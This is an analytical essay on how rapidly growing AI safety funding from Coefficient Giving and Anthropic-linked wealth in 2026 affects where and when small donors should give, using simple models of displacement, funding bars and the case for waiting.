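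The announcements about global health explain the second reason more fully. If other donors are going to pay for the good projects of 2028, a dollar saved until then will do less good, and a funder should spend more of its money now. In 2016 a similar comparison favoured saving, because Karnofsky thought the last dollar might do more good than malaria nets. The comparison later favoured spending because Coefficient Giving expected more money in later years, including from Good Ventures itself. By December 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that Good Ventures' assets had grown about 50 percent since the end of 2023. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. A *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reported that his stake was expected to be worth billions.

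Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster. In July, Coefficient Giving listed this as the third reason for its increase in global health spending, but in November Reid called it the main one. The spending rate therefore depends partly on what two people want, which makes it harder for outsiders to predict.

### Larger grants and faster decisions

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will expand work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Staff have also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

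A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for starting an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Through its new Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving also looks for people who might found ambitious organisations, especially among employees of the leading AI companies.

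Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the most important ones, and it names staff time as the main limit on its work. The whole field is short of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job and that they would soon direct over $1 billion a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and both have an interest in recruiting grantmakers. However, Hazell's estimates support the claim of a shortage, since even 60 grantmakers would each have to direct over $16 million a year on average.

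If 45 people direct $1 billion a year, each of them moves about $22 million, or roughly $100,000 per working day. Spending two days on a $50,000 proposal then displaces about $200,000 in other grants. Suppose those grants would do 2 units of good per dollar, and unspent money does 1. Not making them loses 200,000 units, so the small project has to do at least 5 units per dollar to be worth investigating. A grantmaker could reasonably decline to look at a project that does 4 units per dollar, even though that is twice as good as the usual grant.

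A small donor who already knows the applicant doesn't have this cost. The calculation overstates this donor's advantage when a funder has a quick process for small grants, as Open Philanthropy's field-building team did. But it explains how a funder can have more money than ever and still miss good projects, and why the projects it misses are likely to be small.

### The funds open to small donors

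Donors who don't know any applicants can give to a fund. Manifund gave away about $6 million in 2025 through 234 grants, which averaged roughly $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund distributes about $3 million a year, though it hasn't published a payout report in a long time. Longview mainly advises large donors, but it also runs the public Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 that fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each.

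Together these come to roughly $10.5 million a year, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed on an average day in August. Some of the $10.5 million comes from larger funders who give through Manifund, not from small donors.

The funds suit different purposes. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants in 2025, for policy work in the US and Europe and for research such as testing what AI systems can do. Longview's staff estimate how likely each group is to get the money elsewhere, so donors don't have to work out q. Longview's private funds, open to people giving over $100,000, are more likely to support riskier or confidential projects. Manifund is a better fit for very small or unusual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund has traditionally served individuals and new projects, but it is reorganising and its grants may be late, so donors who choose it for speed may want to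 ask about timing first.

Small projects are also becoming easier for rich donors to find. Lightcone Commons takes applications from both Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and its evaluators can recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied. A project on Manifund that no large funder would have noticed in 2024 may now have a reasonable chance of getting Tallinn's or Moskovitz's money. Prospective funders can read the applications and almost all of the evaluations before committing anything, so a donor who gets access can check whether a project is as neglected as it looks.

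### Has the bar fallen?

Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar for global health from about 2,100x to 2,000x in December 2025 and to 1,000x in July 2026. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its bar from eight to six times its benchmark.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published a bar for AI safety, so donors must infer whether it has moved. Open Philanthropy's old rule of thumb was that halving the money available doubles the value of the next dollar. Commitments in 2026 will be at least 2.85 times those of 2025. Under the rule of thumb, if the supply of good projects grew by 50 percent, the rate Berger estimated in 2024, the value of the next dollar would fall to 1.5 ÷ 2.85, or 53 percent of what it was. The supply would have to nearly triple in a year for the bar to stay the same.

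That would be remarkable growth, but some of it did happen. Berger wrote in March that better AI models had made it easier to do productive technical safety research, and that the field was now short of money and people rather than useful ideas. The larger grants are also spread over several years, so 2.85 overstates the growth in yearly spending. If yearly spending only doubled, the same calculation gives a fall of a quarter.

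Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, had the impression that the field might be back in a period of freewheeling grants like 2022. This is one person's impression, and it concerns people who give away other donors' money, not Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving still rejects good proposals, but that doesn't show that its bar is high, since it rejects some only because they would take too long to investigate. A donor should probably assume that the bar for AI grants has fallen, perhaps by a quarter to a half, and that many small projects above it still have no money.

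### What the growth does to a small gift

Faster spending changes the value of a gift in three ways if the large funder likes the project. The funder is more likely to pay (q rises), it has already funded the best projects of that kind (V falls), and its saved dollars do less good because it has more of them (L falls). A project it hasn't seen or won't fund avoids most of this. With invented numbers, and L falling from 1 to 0.5:

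| Project | Gift in 2024 | Gift in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The funder likes it | q = 0.5, V = 2, E = 1.5 | q = 0.8, V = 1.2, E = 0.64 |
| The funder hasn't seen it | q = 0.1, V = 2, E = 1.9 | q = 0.2, V = 2, E = 1.7 |
| The funder won't fund it | q = 0, V = 2, E = 2 | q = 0, V = 2, E = 2 |

Donors who gave to well-known groups without looking further lost some of their gift's value in 2024, but those who do the same in 2026 lose well over half of it. If Lightcone Commons raises q to 0.5 for the unseen project, that project's E falls to 1.25, still about twice the E of the project the funder likes.

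Large grants may still have some effect on the projects in the last two rows. If they push up salaries across the field, a group funded by small donations has to pay more for the same researcher or lose them to Redwood. If the group's costs rise by a quarter, V falls from 2 to 1.6. This would hurt groups that hire experienced engineers more than someone working alone on a modest stipend.

### Giving now to start things

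In July 2026, Berger advised donors who could easily sell their assets to spend faster, in a public conversation with the political theorist Rob Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. If much more money is coming, he argued, there may be fewer good gaps to fill later, and organisations that grow now will be able to use the new money well. (*Asterisk*, a magazine, receives funding from Coefficient Giving.)

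Berger's example of an early bet is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort under its own name had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. A wealthy individual could have made that first grant, and much smaller gifts helped start Timaeus. But Berger chose his example from a decade of grants, and he admitted that the ones that did best often hadn't looked promising at first. A donor today would have to pick the next MATS from many similar student projects.

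The argument also depends on how much other donors will give and when. Berger thought the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and donors connected with Anthropic might together have $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. At a spending rate of 10 percent, which Berger thought was not crazy, the $400 billion would supply $40 billion a year for all causes. Reich replied that even in earlier periods when the rich made public promises to give, they gave only 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year. At 1 percent, the $400 billion would supply $4 billion a year. New donors can get an immediate tax deduction by putting money into a donor-advised fund,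 an account for later gifts, and US law never requires them to pay it out.

If 5 percent of the new money goes to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year on Berger's figure or $200 million on Reich's. The outside list's expectations for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion for the field, with some money counted twice. If the value of a gift is inversely proportional to total funding, a donor who waits until the new money arrives needs an investment return of 111 percent to break even on Berger's figure, but only 11 percent on Reich's. The case for giving now is therefore very strong on Berger's figure and fairly weak on Reich's, before counting the risk that money stops being useful.

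Reich also replied to his own objection. People who expect powerful AI within ten years, followed by material abundance, have reason to give quickly because philanthropy may be less needed afterwards. Many Anthropic employees probably expect something like that. Berger's higher figure is therefore believable, though he warned that the range of outcomes was very wide and that Coefficient Giving would advise on well under half of the money.

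### Giving only where large funders can't or won't

Some donors care less about when they give than about whether a large funder could make the same grants. In *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had sold some OpenAI shares, listed about $460,000 of gifts, including $100,000 that Manifund had given him to distribute. He had started out giving "on behalf of the AI safety community" but decided that this was a mistake. Because he had only a tiny share of the community's money and some unusual views about research, he thought he could do more good by backing people whose work he was especially well placed to judge. Looking back, he would have halved a $100,000 grant to a group that runs research hackathons and would not have paid for a public debate.

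This reasoning is sound for Ngo and gets stronger as large funders grow, because those funders are likely to pay for whatever the community agrees is good. It is much less helpful to donors without special knowledge. Ngo also didn't want to encourage people with less than a few million dollars in assets to donate, for reasons that had little to do with timing. One reader objected that this threshold excluded nearly everyone.

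The law sometimes prevents large funders from replacing other donors' gifts. In the 2026 US elections, one person could give a federal candidate at most $7,000 across the primary and the general election. A billionaire who had given the maximum couldn't replace anyone else's contribution, so q was zero for direct gifts, however fast the large funders were spending. These gifts are political contributions rather than charitable donations, and only US citizens and permanent residents can make them. Large donors can also spend unlimited amounts on independent advertising, which may partly substitute for direct gifts.

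But a low q helps little if V is also low. Large funders reject many projects because they are bad, and a donor who considers only who else is paying will find many of these. Using the numbers in the table, a project the funder won't fund has to produce at least 0.64 units per dollar to match one it likes. That standard is low, but such projects vary far more in value, and some could do harm.

### Waiting while large funders cover the present

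If large funders are already paying for most good projects, a donor might reasonably save their money until that changes. MacAskill's argument for saving instead relies on investment growth and on the work that AI will be able to do later, and he thought it was much weaker for small donors. The argument that fits small donors better depends on Coefficient Giving's description of its faster spending as a bet that other funders will "pick up the baton". In July, Coefficient Giving warned that the money it expects might never appear. If it spends heavily for a few years and nobody follows, funding will then be scarce, and donors who saved will have excellent projects to choose from.

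Waiting also gives a donor time to learn. In a 2025 discussion about selling shares in AI companies, one reader gave a hypothetical example in which $1 for a donor's favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. If the donor might find a better project by then, $1.40 to spend on any project next year could be just as good as $1 today. Waiting would then make sense at an expected return above 40 percent, rather than 70. Others replied that people learn mostly from what gets funded, so they would learn less in a year when everyone waited. That is a good argument against the whole field waiting, but one donor keeping $10,000 doesn't noticeably slow the field's learning.

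In July, Coefficient Giving advised GiveWell's donors against waiting. It thought the case for giving immediately, instead of a year later, was still strong because charities needed to build capacity. That reason is weaker for a small gift to a group that has just received $70 million, and stronger for a gift to a new group with three employees.

A crash in AI companies' value is the likeliest way for waiting to pay off. Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge about the chance of a drop of around 80 percent within two years. One of them reported that the AI model Claude had put it at 10 percent, and would have guessed higher. Let a gift today be worth 1, and suppose that without a crash the same money is worth 0.7 in two years, after investment returns. With a 10 percent chance of a crash, waiting breaks even if the gift is worth x after one, where

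0.1x + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1

so x = 3.7. If the chance is 25 percent, x only has to be 1.9.

Under Open Philanthropy's old rule, an 80 percent fall in total AI safety funding would make a gift worth five times as much, so waiting would be better even at 10 percent. The fall would probably be smaller, since not all of the large funders' wealth is in AI and many groups have grants that run for two or three more years. Another of the people Chen asked suggested that money would be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly and the danger would be less urgent. If money were worth half as much, the gift would be worth 2.5 times as much instead of five, and waiting would be worse at 10 percent but better at 25. A donor who wants to prepare for a crash could keep part of the money in cash or government bonds and give the rest now to a project that Coefficient Giving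 hasn't found.
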